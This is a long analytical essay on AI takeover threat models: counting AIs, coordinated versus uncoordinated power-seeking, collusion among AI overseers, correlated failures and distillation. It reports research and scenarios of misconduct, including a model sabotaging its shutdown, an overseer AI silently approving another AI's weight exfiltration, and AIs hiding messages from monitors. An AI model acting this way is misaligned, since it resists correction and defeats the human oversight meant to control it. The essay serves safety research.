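This defence changes what "bounded" means. The translation service in the 2019 report was protected against power-seeking both because it had no use for power and because it couldn't plan anything except a translation. A foundation model working as a translator may be able to plan much more. Its safety depends on whether training and instructions keep it to that role, and its owner can give the same model a long-term goal the next day. The engineering project could still consist of designers, critics and testers, but one model might fill all of those roles.

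The idea that general intelligence could be collective has persisted. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, discusses a "patchwork" AGI, in which agents that each fall short of general intelligence reach it as a group by combining their skills. This is close to Drexler's fourth premise, except that the components are agents, so the paper doesn't rely on narrow tasks for safety. It proposes controlled markets in which agents trade with one another, with audits, reputation records and human oversight, because a group can cause harm that tests of its individual members would miss.

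### Whether a world of services would be safer

Drexler's case for safety rests partly on having AI systems check one another. A client can ask several systems for proposals and several others to criticise them, and a single honest critic may be enough to expose a deception. To make collusion difficult, he would use many systems with different training, information and roles. Each would start without memories of earlier tasks and see little of the others' work. Foundation models make some of this easier because developers can start a fresh instance for every question. However, critics that share a base model are less independent than the separately developed ones Drexler describes.

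Drexler also suggests a way to get advice from a superintelligent system without encouraging it to manipulate people. Suppose a plan is worth V to a client who follows it, and the chance that the client follows it is q. Counting a rejected plan as worth nothing, the expected benefit is q × V. An adviser trained to maximise this benefit can raise it either by improving the plan or by becoming more persuasive. If the adviser exaggerates the merits of a plan worth 80 and 90% of clients accept it, the expected benefit is 72 (0.9 × 80). If it honestly describes a plan worth 100 and half of them accept, the expected benefit is only 50 (0.5 × 100), so it would recommend the worse plan. Drexler would train the adviser to maximise V alone, which assumes the client follows the plan. Persuasion would then not improve its score, and it would recommend the better plan. Developers would have to choose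 this method, and Drexler warns that competition for customers may favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

His most ambitious claim is that services could protect the world from agents built later. Defenders could use superintelligent systems to watch for attacks, plan responses and secure computers, and they could have far more resources than any new agent. In Carlsmith's framework, this would lower a rogue AI's chance of success, whatever its goals.

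The defence needs time to prepare. Drexler argues at length that services can come before dangerous agents, but his reasons for expecting a long gap between them are weak. He thought all-purpose agents required conceptual breakthroughs and services did not. But if somebody can make an agent by connecting a planner to a system that carries out plans, the gap could be very short. Foundation models strengthen this objection, because the same model can supply both parts. Defenders would still have help from AI, but it might arrive at about the same time as the agents they were defending against.

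Ngo accepts that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he doesn't conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on services. In his illustration, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers the total risk by 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths lowers it by only 4.5. The same reasoning applies to any argument that a world of services is safer. If unified agents are likely to arrive eventually, the danger they pose may still deserve most of the attention.

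Drexler's later view is compatible with this. He assumed that concern about agents was important and described his reframing as an addition to it. He wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge relatively easily, perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power. That threat includes harm from services that do exactly what their owners ask, and limiting each service to a bounded task does nothing to prevent such harm.

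### Which premises survive

Drexler's critique bears most directly on the second of Carlsmith's six premises, that people have strong incentives to build AIs that plan and understand what they could gain from power. If services could do all the same work as cheaply, the incentive would be weak. Foundation models have made that hard to argue, because turning a general model into an agent takes little further work and developers now sell agents that carry out long tasks from start to finish. The critique doesn't challenge the first premise, that such systems are possible and affordable, and comprehensive services would even help make it true.

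Drexler's case is stronger against the claim that safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Developers who give AI systems bounded roles can test components separately, limit what each one knows, and have a human decide whether to carry out a plan, so less depends on any one system's motives. These options don't show that an agent with a long-term goal would have good motives, and they don't help if developers reject them as too slow.

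Drexler's critique most damages the assumption that the first AI with general ability will be one agent far ahead of everything else. The single-AI story depends on this assumption, but it is not among Carlsmith's premises. Like Carlsmith, Drexler expects a superintelligent agent to arrive in a world that already has other capable AIs, so its superintelligence would not automatically give it a decisive strategic advantage. He leaves open whether a developer could still gain such an advantage through a sudden advance, and whether several misaligned agents, each too weak to win alone, could together end human control.

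## When many copies count as one AI

Anyone who asks about "several agents, each too weak to win alone" assumes that we can count them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an imagined example, set in 2030, in which counting them is hard. A householder lets a Claude agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on an OpenAI model, and sends small open-source Qwen agents to probe the router. Three months later the FBI arrives, because at least one of these AIs has connected the house to a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The Claudes may have been eighteen agents or only one, or all the AIs together may have been a single agent.

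Arbel and colleagues want to know whom the law should hold responsible, so they have to decide when two AIs count as the same one. The risk argument requires the same decision, because Carlsmith classifies power-seeking by how many AIs take part. He calls it *unilateral* if one AI acts, *coordinated* if several work together, and *uncoordinated* if several act independently.

### Four criteria

Under the strictest criterion, every running copy of a model, called an *instance*, is a separate AI. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which a developer can load onto as many machines as it can afford. Carlsmith now uses this criterion because it is simple, though he expects it to give some odd results.

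"One running copy" can mean more than one thing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a company can send successive messages in one chat to servers in New York, Texas and California, while each server handles many other chats. If we count by hardware, the user has talked to three AIs. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count *virtual instances*. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. By that count, the chat involves one AI, or two if the company switches models halfway through. The philosopher David Chalmers would still count one after a switch, because he counts by conversation thread, even when the model changes. This debate is about where an AI's mind would be, if it has one, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer.

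A second criterion treats all copies of the same weights as one AI. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit (2025) thinks this is probably the most common view in AI safety. He compares AIs to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system. The other trees will stand if you chop one down, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest organism on Earth. It would be hard to say whether a cutting planted in another state was still Pando.

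Carlsmith used to have a third criterion, under which a group of AIs was one agent if its members belonged to the same *lineage* and were working towards the same *impartial* goal. A lineage includes copies of the same weights, later versions of them, and new AIs that the old ones trained. A goal is impartial if it doesn't depend on which of them achieves it or benefits. On this view, you and your clones are one agent if you are altruistic but not if you are selfish. Your friend Bob is a separate agent even if he shares your altruistic values, because he has a different history.

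Under the fourth criterion, a group counts as one if it acts as a unit, which is how we often count states. France is one party to a treaty and also tens of millions of people. It can be one party because its government can make a decision and get most officials and soldiers to carry it out. In a civil war, the same people might form two powers. This criterion fits Bostrom's singleton, but we can't apply it until we know whether the AIs will cooperate, which is usually what we want to find out.

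Arbel and colleagues propose a legal way to make such groups visible. AIs would run companies that people own, and each company would hold its own money and computing power. An AI running a company would have a reason to share control of these resources only with AIs that had the same goals, so each company should come to behave like one agent. The proposal assumes that the managing AIs can tell which other AIs share their goals.

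### Where the criteria disagree

The criteria give these counts for six difficult cases:

| Case | Each running copy | Same weights | Shared impartial goal and lineage | Acts as a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that each want power for themselves | Many | One | Many | Many, unless they make a deal |
| One escaped copy that multiplies | Many | One | One, if the copies share an impartial goal | One, while they cooperate |
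| One chat answered by several copies | Several | One | One, if the copies share an impartial goal | One |
| Two companies' models with the same goals | At least two | Two | Two | One if they work together |
| A model trained on another's outputs | At least two | Two | One, if the goal carried over | One if they work together |
| The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | One model, in successive versions | One, if they shared an impartial goal | One group, with human help |

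Counting AIs by their weights is a problem when each copy wants power for itself. Arbel and colleagues call such goals *indexical*, meaning they are met only if a particular agent meets them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If a copy of an AI with such goals escapes, the AI that stays behind gains nothing.

Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. But if the twins, with the same genes as before, are both happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free. The law then has to treat them as one agent.

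We know little about which kind of twin current AIs resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again if shut down, the models that had already resisted did so more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the new wording also made the shutdown sound permanent, and the models may have reacted to that. Whether AIs care about their copies matters in practice because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly to give them less reason to avoid shutdown. That promise would not reduce the incentive for an AI that cares only about finishing its current conversation.

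Counting each running copy as a separate AI works badly when several copies answer the same chat. Carlsmith admits that it feels wrong to call these copies several AIs, and that his criterion depends heavily on how a company stores and accesses the weights.

The example of the two companies' models shows that shared ancestry can matter less than it seems to. If both models have exactly the same impartial goal, each has a reason to help the other, even though Carlsmith's earlier criterion counts them as two, like you and Bob. A shared history makes AIs more likely to have the same goals, but if they have the same goals anyway, it adds little to their motive for cooperating. It could still help them communicate. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* (2024) suggests that models with a common training history may represent concepts in similar ways, which would make it easier for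 them to hide messages in ordinary text.

Training a model on another AI's outputs can pass on that AI's character without copying any weights. Kulveit thinks that, with enough data, a developer could probably re-create the character fairly faithfully. Carlsmith's earlier criterion includes new AIs that old ones train to share their goals, but it isn't clear whether it also includes a model whose developer trained it on the outputs of a rival's model. For the risk argument, the main question is whether the new model picked up the original AI's goals along with its character.

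### The Navier–Stokes agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. They proved that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

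All the agents that searched for the proof ran on one internal model, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company divided them into groups and let agents message others in their group. It asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so copies of the same model had opposite assignments. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups. When a further trained version of the model became available during the work, OpenAI moved the agents to it.

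The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to convert the proof into a form a computer could check. In the whole effort on this problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents probably did most of their thinking separately.

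About 10,000 AIs found the proof if we count running copies. If we count exact weights, there were at least two, because the model changed partway through, and GPT-6 Astra adds one more. Under Carlsmith's earlier criterion, the change of version would not matter as long as the goal stayed the same. By the fourth criterion, the groups started as separate teams and became more like one when OpenAI pooled their results. The combined team also included people, who moved agents from other problems and decided what to share between groups.

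None of these counts measures how dangerous the agents would have been if they had been misaligned. To judge that, we would need to know whether they shared a goal apart from their assignments, and whether they could have pursued it without the channels that OpenAI gave them.

### Shared goals, correlated failures and coordination

Carlsmith recommends keeping track of why it matters whether there is one AI or several, however we count them. It matters mostly because of three properties: whether the AIs want the same outcome, whether misalignment in one makes misalignment in the others likely, and whether they can coordinate. Copies of a model will often have all three, but each can occur without the others.

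We can't tell whether two AIs have the same goals just by checking whether they have the same weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a game in which one model plays the red, blue and green players. If developers reward each red move only for red's results, and do the same for the other colours, red has no direct incentive to help green, even though the same model plays both. Developers could also have Claude and GPT take turns and reward both for their joint result, which would train them to pursue that result together despite having different weights. In either case, the reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the intended goal.

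Correlated failures don't require a shared goal, since selfish copies can all be misaligned for the same reason. Suppose humans keep control unless ten AIs are all misaligned, and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the ten are exact copies and any misalignment comes from their weights, the probability is 10%. For separately trained models, the probability could be anywhere between these figures, depending on how strongly their failures are correlated. Even exact copies may behave differently, because they receive different instructions and face different situations.

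Coordination also depends on how people set the AIs up. Carlsmith points out that a single copy is coordinated with itself by default, while developers can monitor messages between copies. Within one conversation, a model can also pass information forward that never appears in the text. As it reads each token, it stores internal results (*activations*) that it can use when it processes later ones. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 64,000 separate links to earlier text when it processes the 101st token:

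8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000

These links can matter when a model checks its own work. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a developer who asks a model to write code and then, in the same conversation, to check it for security flaws. If the activations from the first request contain a signal that it is time to rebel, the model can use that signal both when it writes the code and when it checks it. The developer can prevent this by putting a new instruction at the start of the text for the check, so that the model has to process everything again instead of reusing the old activations. But the same model might still reach the same decision when it reads the same text.

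Kulveit thinks AIs might even coordinate without passing any information. If an AI expects similar systems to act in a certain way, it may take that as evidence that it will do the same, or as a reason to. He suggests trying to fence with yourself, holding a toothpick in each hand. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other. He worries that setting AIs against each other as a safety measure could similarly produce a staged fight. The comparison is imperfect, since one brain controls both hands, whereas two running instances of an AI may have no connection.

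### One takeover under two names

If one misaligned instance escapes from its developer, makes a thousand copies of itself, and the copies take over the world, whether the power-seeking is coordinated or unilateral depends on how we count AIs. It is coordinated if each running copy is a separate AI, and unilateral if all copies of the same weights are one AI. Carlsmith now counts copies separately, but he is inclined to call this case unilateral because the loss of control began with a single AI. Either way, the copies have the same goals, abilities and opponents.

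The label "unilateral" can also stay the same when the danger changes. Suppose instead that a thousand instances of the model already work for a thousand different companies, and they all turn against their owners. This is still unilateral if we count AIs by their weights. But these instances have different instructions, and they need some way to choose the same moment to act. If one moves early, the developer may be able to shut down the rest. The escaped instance, by contrast, could give its copies a plan before they separated, and no employer was watching them.

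Copies with the same impartial goal may have very little to negotiate, so the need for thousands of AIs to agree is not enough reason to dismiss a takeover by many AIs. However, the single-AI argument doesn't automatically cover all the instances of a popular model, because they may have no safe way to act together.

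## Three ways many AIs could end human control

Suppose that three companies, A, B and C, each run a frontier AI, and that these AIs handle most of the world's computer security, manufacturing and research. None of them could defeat humanity and the other two. Humans could still lose control in at least three ways:

- *Coordinated power-seeking.* The AIs are misaligned and work together. A's AI breaks into computers that it has no right to use, and B's AI, which is supposed to check A's logs, reports nothing unusual.
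- *Uncoordinated power-seeking.* The AIs are misaligned but act separately. A's AI stops obeying, people ask B's AI to help stop it, and B's AI then stops obeying too, for reasons of its own.
- *Competition among intent-aligned AIs.* An AI is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its owner or user wants. All three AIs do, but each company loses business whenever a person has to approve its AI's decisions. The companies drop the approvals one by one, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

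The two kinds of power-seeking are Carlsmith's categories, and the example of B's AI failing just when people need it is also his.

### What each case has to assume

In all three cases, the AIs must hold enough power between them, or be able to take enough, to settle what happens to humans. The other premises differ:

| Premise | Coordinated power-seeking | Uncoordinated power-seeking | Competition among intent-aligned AIs |
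|---|---|---|---|
| Several powerful AIs are misaligned | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The AIs are able to coordinate | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Coordinating is in their interest | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| They prefer this coalition to one with humans | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The failures fall close together in time | Follows from the plan | Needed | Not needed |
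| Competition penalises human control | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Humans can't agree to restrain the competition | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Carlsmith illustrates the premises about coordination by asking why a large group of people, or of psychopaths, doesn't band together to steal Bob's belongings. Ethics and the law partly explain this, but the thieves would also be hard to organise, each would get only a small share, and they have no particular reason to choose Bob. Misaligned AIs with different values face similar problems. They would have to divide whatever they won, and might do better in a deal that left some humans with a real share of power.

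Having to divide the winnings can greatly raise the chance of success an AI needs before going rogue is worthwhile. Suppose an AI values sole control of the world at 1, failure at 0 and its present life at 0.2. Acting alone, it needs a better than 20% chance of success. If it must split the winnings equally with three partners, and a quarter of the world is worth a quarter as much to it, success is worth only 0.25 and it needs a better than 80% chance. AIs that share an impartial goal avoid this problem, because success by any of them achieves the goal they all have.

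AIs that act separately don't need to make a deal, but they also can't agree on when to rebel. If one AI rebels in March and people regain control of it by June, they can use its help against another AI that rebels in November. The argument that uncoordinated AIs could end human control therefore needs a reason why they would rebel at about the same time, such as a shared flaw or one revolt setting off others.

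Competition among obedient AIs would end human control only if oversight puts competitors at a disadvantage and no law imposes the same oversight on all of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight may become uncompetitive, and that states will feel the same pressure from rival states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that those who don't put power first tend to lose influence to those who do, even if their AI is aligned. A law that required the same oversight of every competitor would remove this disadvantage, but it would have to cover all of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that if only some countries hold back on AI, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power.

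These cases are alternatives, so an objection to one may not affect the others. For example, proof that AIs could never coordinate would rule out only the coordinated case.

### When no AI goes rogue

Carlsmith counts an AI as rogue only if neither its user nor its designer intended its power-seeking. Coordinated and uncoordinated power-seeking both involve rogue AIs, so neither covers a world in which every AI does what its owner wants.

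He leaves that world out on purpose. If people who haven't been manipulated or coerced give AIs enough power to run civilisation, he doesn't call the result a loss of control, although he accepts that it could be bad. He thinks writers on alignment have too often treated two problems as one: preventing AIs from seeking power in unintended ways, and making sure that things go well when AIs have power that people meant them to have.

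The distinction is useful, but it is hard to say what is voluntary when many people make the choice. Each company in the example chose to drop its own approvals, but none chose a world in which people can't take the decisions back. Carlsmith's 2021 argument ends with humans disempowered without having chosen it, and competition could lead to the same outcome without the misaligned power-seeking in his fourth premise.

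*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. The paper also stresses that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a company might have perfect control of its own AI while people as a whole can no longer decide how much of the economy AIs should run.

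Replacing one of the companies might change very little. If company A brings back its approvals and loses its customers, B and C take over the work, and the process continues. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP) for a process that isn't very sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells stories in which humanity dies out through AI although no single human or machine is the cause.

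Speed doesn't define this kind of loss, though writers often call it gradual. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and treats the number of agents as a further question. Misaligned AIs could take power over decades, and obedient AIs could push people out of important decisions within weeks if their owners were desperate enough.

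### An overseer that stays silent

Some situations are hard to classify. For example, an AI overseer might watch another AI copy its own weights to an outside server and approve the action, even though the two have never exchanged a message about it.

Carlsmith counts AIs as coordinating if they work together by anticipating each other's behaviour, even without communicating. For example, an AI overseer might recognise that another AI is trying to escape and approve its actions because it wants the escape to succeed or expects the same favour later. If the overseer instead stays silent to avoid an investigation that might uncover its own break-ins, the case is closer to uncoordinated power-seeking, since helping the other AI isn't its reason for staying silent.

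The overseer may not be seeking power. It might have malfunctioned and missed the copying, or it might have learned the wrong task. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how an overseer could do better at its objective by predicting what a human would expect to see than by reporting what the other AI did. In both cases only the escaping AI is seeking power, so the power-seeking is unilateral.

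What people should do about an overseer's silence depends on the reason for it. A more capable overseer might notice what a weaker one missed, but if the overseer is colluding, extra capability could make matters worse. Blocking messages between the AIs may not prevent collusion either. Hammond and colleagues note that AIs' decisions can become correlated through a common cause, and shared training could be one. An overseer trained differently would be less likely to know what the other AI expected of it.

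### Obedient AIs at war

Carlsmith considers a dictator whose AI general invades another country and seizes its territory. If the dictator intended this, the general hasn't gone rogue. It goes rogue if it starts to ignore instructions or refuses to hand back the army. Likewise, if two states are at war and each has an AI general that does exactly what its government wants, the war involves neither coordinated nor uncoordinated power-seeking.

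The war isn't necessarily an example of competition that disempowers humans either. If one government conquers the other, some people lose control to other people, but humans as a whole keep it. The war becomes an example if relying on human judgement puts a government at too great a disadvantage. A government that has people review every strike may lose to one that reviews none, so both stop reviewing, and neither dares to resume first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices.

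Obedient AIs may also make wars harder to contain. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents controlled eight simulated nations. All five language models tested escalated in some way, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful alternatives. Those models are now several generations old, and the simulated nations had no citizens to answer to, but the result still shows that an AI can act as a national leader without showing any particular restraint.

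If a doomsday cult orders its AI to destroy the world, that is misuse. It falls outside the three cases because the AI obeys and no competitor forced the cult to give the order. Misuse could end human control whether there is one powerful AI or many.

### From obedience to revolt

Competition among obedient AIs can also make it easier for misaligned ones to take control. Carlsmith places loss-of-control scenarios on a spectrum by how much of their power the AIs seized and how much people had already given them. At one end, an AI escapes from a secure laboratory where it had almost no power. At the other, people have handed over the companies, courts and armies before any AI goes rogue. An AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage it more easily.

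The AIs may not stay obedient. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AIs in which human control has favoured the aligned ones. Once that control ends, the outcome depends on which type multiplies fastest. If the least aligned type does, the aligned types' share shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster when more generations of AI pass within one human generation. Humans can preserve alignment by continuing to offer benefits that favour aligned AIs. If they wait to target those benefits well, they can still reverse the trend, but the aligned types will have to recover from a smaller share. So a world of competing, obedient AIs could become one of misaligned AIs acting separately, without any AI having planned the change.

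### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues instead classify the failures of groups of AIs by whether people want the AIs to cooperate and whether the AIs have the same objectives. In *miscoordination*, AIs with the same objective fail to work together. In *conflict*, AIs whose objectives partly differ fail to cooperate, and so miss a result that would have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want.

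Coordinated power-seeking is a form of collusion. The definition covers both AIs that would normally compete, like companies that fix prices, and AIs that share a misaligned objective.

Competition among obedient AIs is often a form of conflict. In an invented example, two companies earn 10 each if both keep human approvals and 8 each if both drop them. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. Each company earns more by dropping approvals whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn 8 instead of 10. They have a reason to sign an agreement to keep the approvals, if each can check that the other is complying.

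But suppose they earn 11 each when both drop the approvals. Both companies are then content, so there is no conflict between them by Hammond and colleagues' definition. Everyone else may still have lost the ability to influence what the companies' AIs do. The companies now have no reason to restrain themselves, so restraint has to come from outside.

Uncoordinated power-seeking does not fit clearly into the classification. Rogue AIs may fight one another after humans lose control, which would be conflict. But humans lose control because several AIs are misaligned, and Hammond and colleagues deliberately exclude problems that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI.

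Miscoordination mostly helps humans here, because it could ruin a joint revolt. Hammond and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 as drivers that had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Misaligned AIs with a common goal might similarly disagree about when to begin. This protection is likely to weaken, though, because the researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They think conflict and collusion may get worse.

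### Which safeguards help

Better alignment would help against both kinds of power-seeking, because both need several misaligned AIs. But it wouldn't be enough to prevent harmful competition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI does the job it was given.

People can try to counter coordinated power-seeking by monitoring the AIs' messages and giving the AIs different incentives, as Carlsmith suggests. Many safety methods rely on one AI to check another, but in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether such methods would withstand collusion. Monitoring messages and varying incentives do little about AIs that rebel separately. In that case, people most need to catch each failure quickly and be able to manage without the AI that failed, so that they can correct the failure before the next one.

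Addressing competition requires rules that bind all the competitors. Kulveit and colleagues discuss compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AIs may own, and taxes on AI revenue to fund human participation. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the greater the gain from evading it.

Some safeguards against one danger increase another. AIs that are good at making and keeping agreements could help their owners avoid a war, but they could use the same skills to collude. Having more independent developers would probably make a joint revolt harder to organise, but each developer would also have more rivals that might gain by dropping human oversight. Merging the developers would reduce that competition but could create the single dominant AI that the original argument was about.

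## Would separately trained AIs be misaligned together?

Coordinated and uncoordinated power-seeking both require several AIs to be misaligned at the same time. When different companies train the AIs, the chance of that depends on whether the AIs' failures have common causes.

### Five families of AI

Suppose five companies each train a family of AIs, and each family has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, there is about a 67% chance that at least one family is misaligned (1 − 0.8^5) and about a 0.03% chance that all five are (0.2^5).

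But the companies might share one fate. Perhaps they all rely on the same training method, and it works for everybody or for nobody. There is then a 20% chance that all five families are misaligned and an 80% chance that none is. Someone who can't tell which arrangement is closer to the truth, and gives each an even chance, should average the two. Since the argument needs nearly all of the most capable AIs to be misaligned, the chance of at least four matters too:

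| | At least one misaligned | At least four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 67% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| One shared fate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Even chance of either | 44% | 10% | 10% |

If any one of the five AIs could end human control alone, correlation lowers the risk, and people would be safer with one shared method than with five unrelated ones. Correlation raises the risk if a takeover requires all or most of the AIs to fail together, so people would then be far safer with five unrelated methods.

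It isn't enough to point out that the companies are separate, because even a small chance that the failures are linked accounts for most of the probability that all five AIs fail. Someone who is 90% sure that the failures are independent still has to put that probability at about 2%, more than sixty times the figure for full independence.

Correlation also makes each failure more informative. In the even-chance case, if inspectors discover that one family is misaligned, the chance that all five are misaligned rises from 10% to 50%. That would be alarming, but it would give people a reason to examine the other four and some idea of what to look for. They could use this warning only if the other families didn't fail first.

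### What the companies have in common

Large language models learn from much of the same public text. They also share a basic design, the transformer, and developers commonly train them further by rewarding answers that human raters like. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests that any of these similarities could cause models from different companies to make the same errors, but doesn't try to separate their effects.

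Buying AIs from several suppliers may therefore provide less variety than it seems to. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when models share a flaw, their matching errors look like agreement. If three AI reviewers approve a piece of code because none of them can spot the hole in it, their supervisor sees only three approvals.

Developers also copy each other's techniques. When one company finds a better way to train models to write code, its rivals have good reason to adopt it. If the method also teaches models to fool whatever scores their work, the rivals' models will learn to do that too.

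Developers' failures can have a common cause even if they don't copy one another. If Carlsmith is right that safe AIs are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy, every developer faces the same difficulty, and companies working independently might all fail because of it.

Separately trained AIs could fail independently, because companies write different rules for their models, reward different behaviour and test for different faults. A badly designed reward at one company need not affect other companies' models.

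### What distillation passes on

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, links companies more directly. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They say DeepSeek has run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

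If the accusation is right, some model families that look separate were trained on outputs from the same models. Four of the six companies allegedly drew on both Claude and GPT models, so a trait of either could have reached all four. The agencies' advice might make this worse. They suggest that American providers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which could introduce the same errors into several families.

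It is harder to say which traits distillation passes on. A student model can pick up any habit, good or bad, that shows in its teacher's worked solutions. But if a developer trains the student only on solutions to coding problems, it may pick up little of how the teacher responds to a dangerous request. Later training can also change whatever the student picked up.

Some traits can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained an ordinary copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Models trained on lists from a misaligned model likewise gave some misaligned answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister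 associations, such as 666.

The effect generally failed when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about, which helps explain the failure.

Hidden traits can sometimes pass between model families too. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) describes passing on a liking for New York City or Catholicism this way through normal-looking text. This may have worked because prose can carry faint associations that a list of numbers can't. A flaw that isn't visible in a model's outputs is still more likely to spread among one company's own models than to a rival's, while a visible bad habit could spread to any model trained on those outputs.

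### Whether models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared errors by taking the questions that two models both get wrong and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. The researchers also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The average pair there matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

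Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they had different makers and designs. In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two.

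Their hiring experiment comes closer to testing whether all the models fail at once. They simulated up to 20 firms filling the same job, each of which used a language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. But some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job, and sensible human employers would have turned them down too.

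Shared errors also make one AI less reliable at checking another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Spiro compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

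This reads too much into the correlations, because both errors contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and each choose a number around 50% at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where half the answers are yes. Their forecasts are unrelated. But both tend to be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no, so their errors are strongly correlated:

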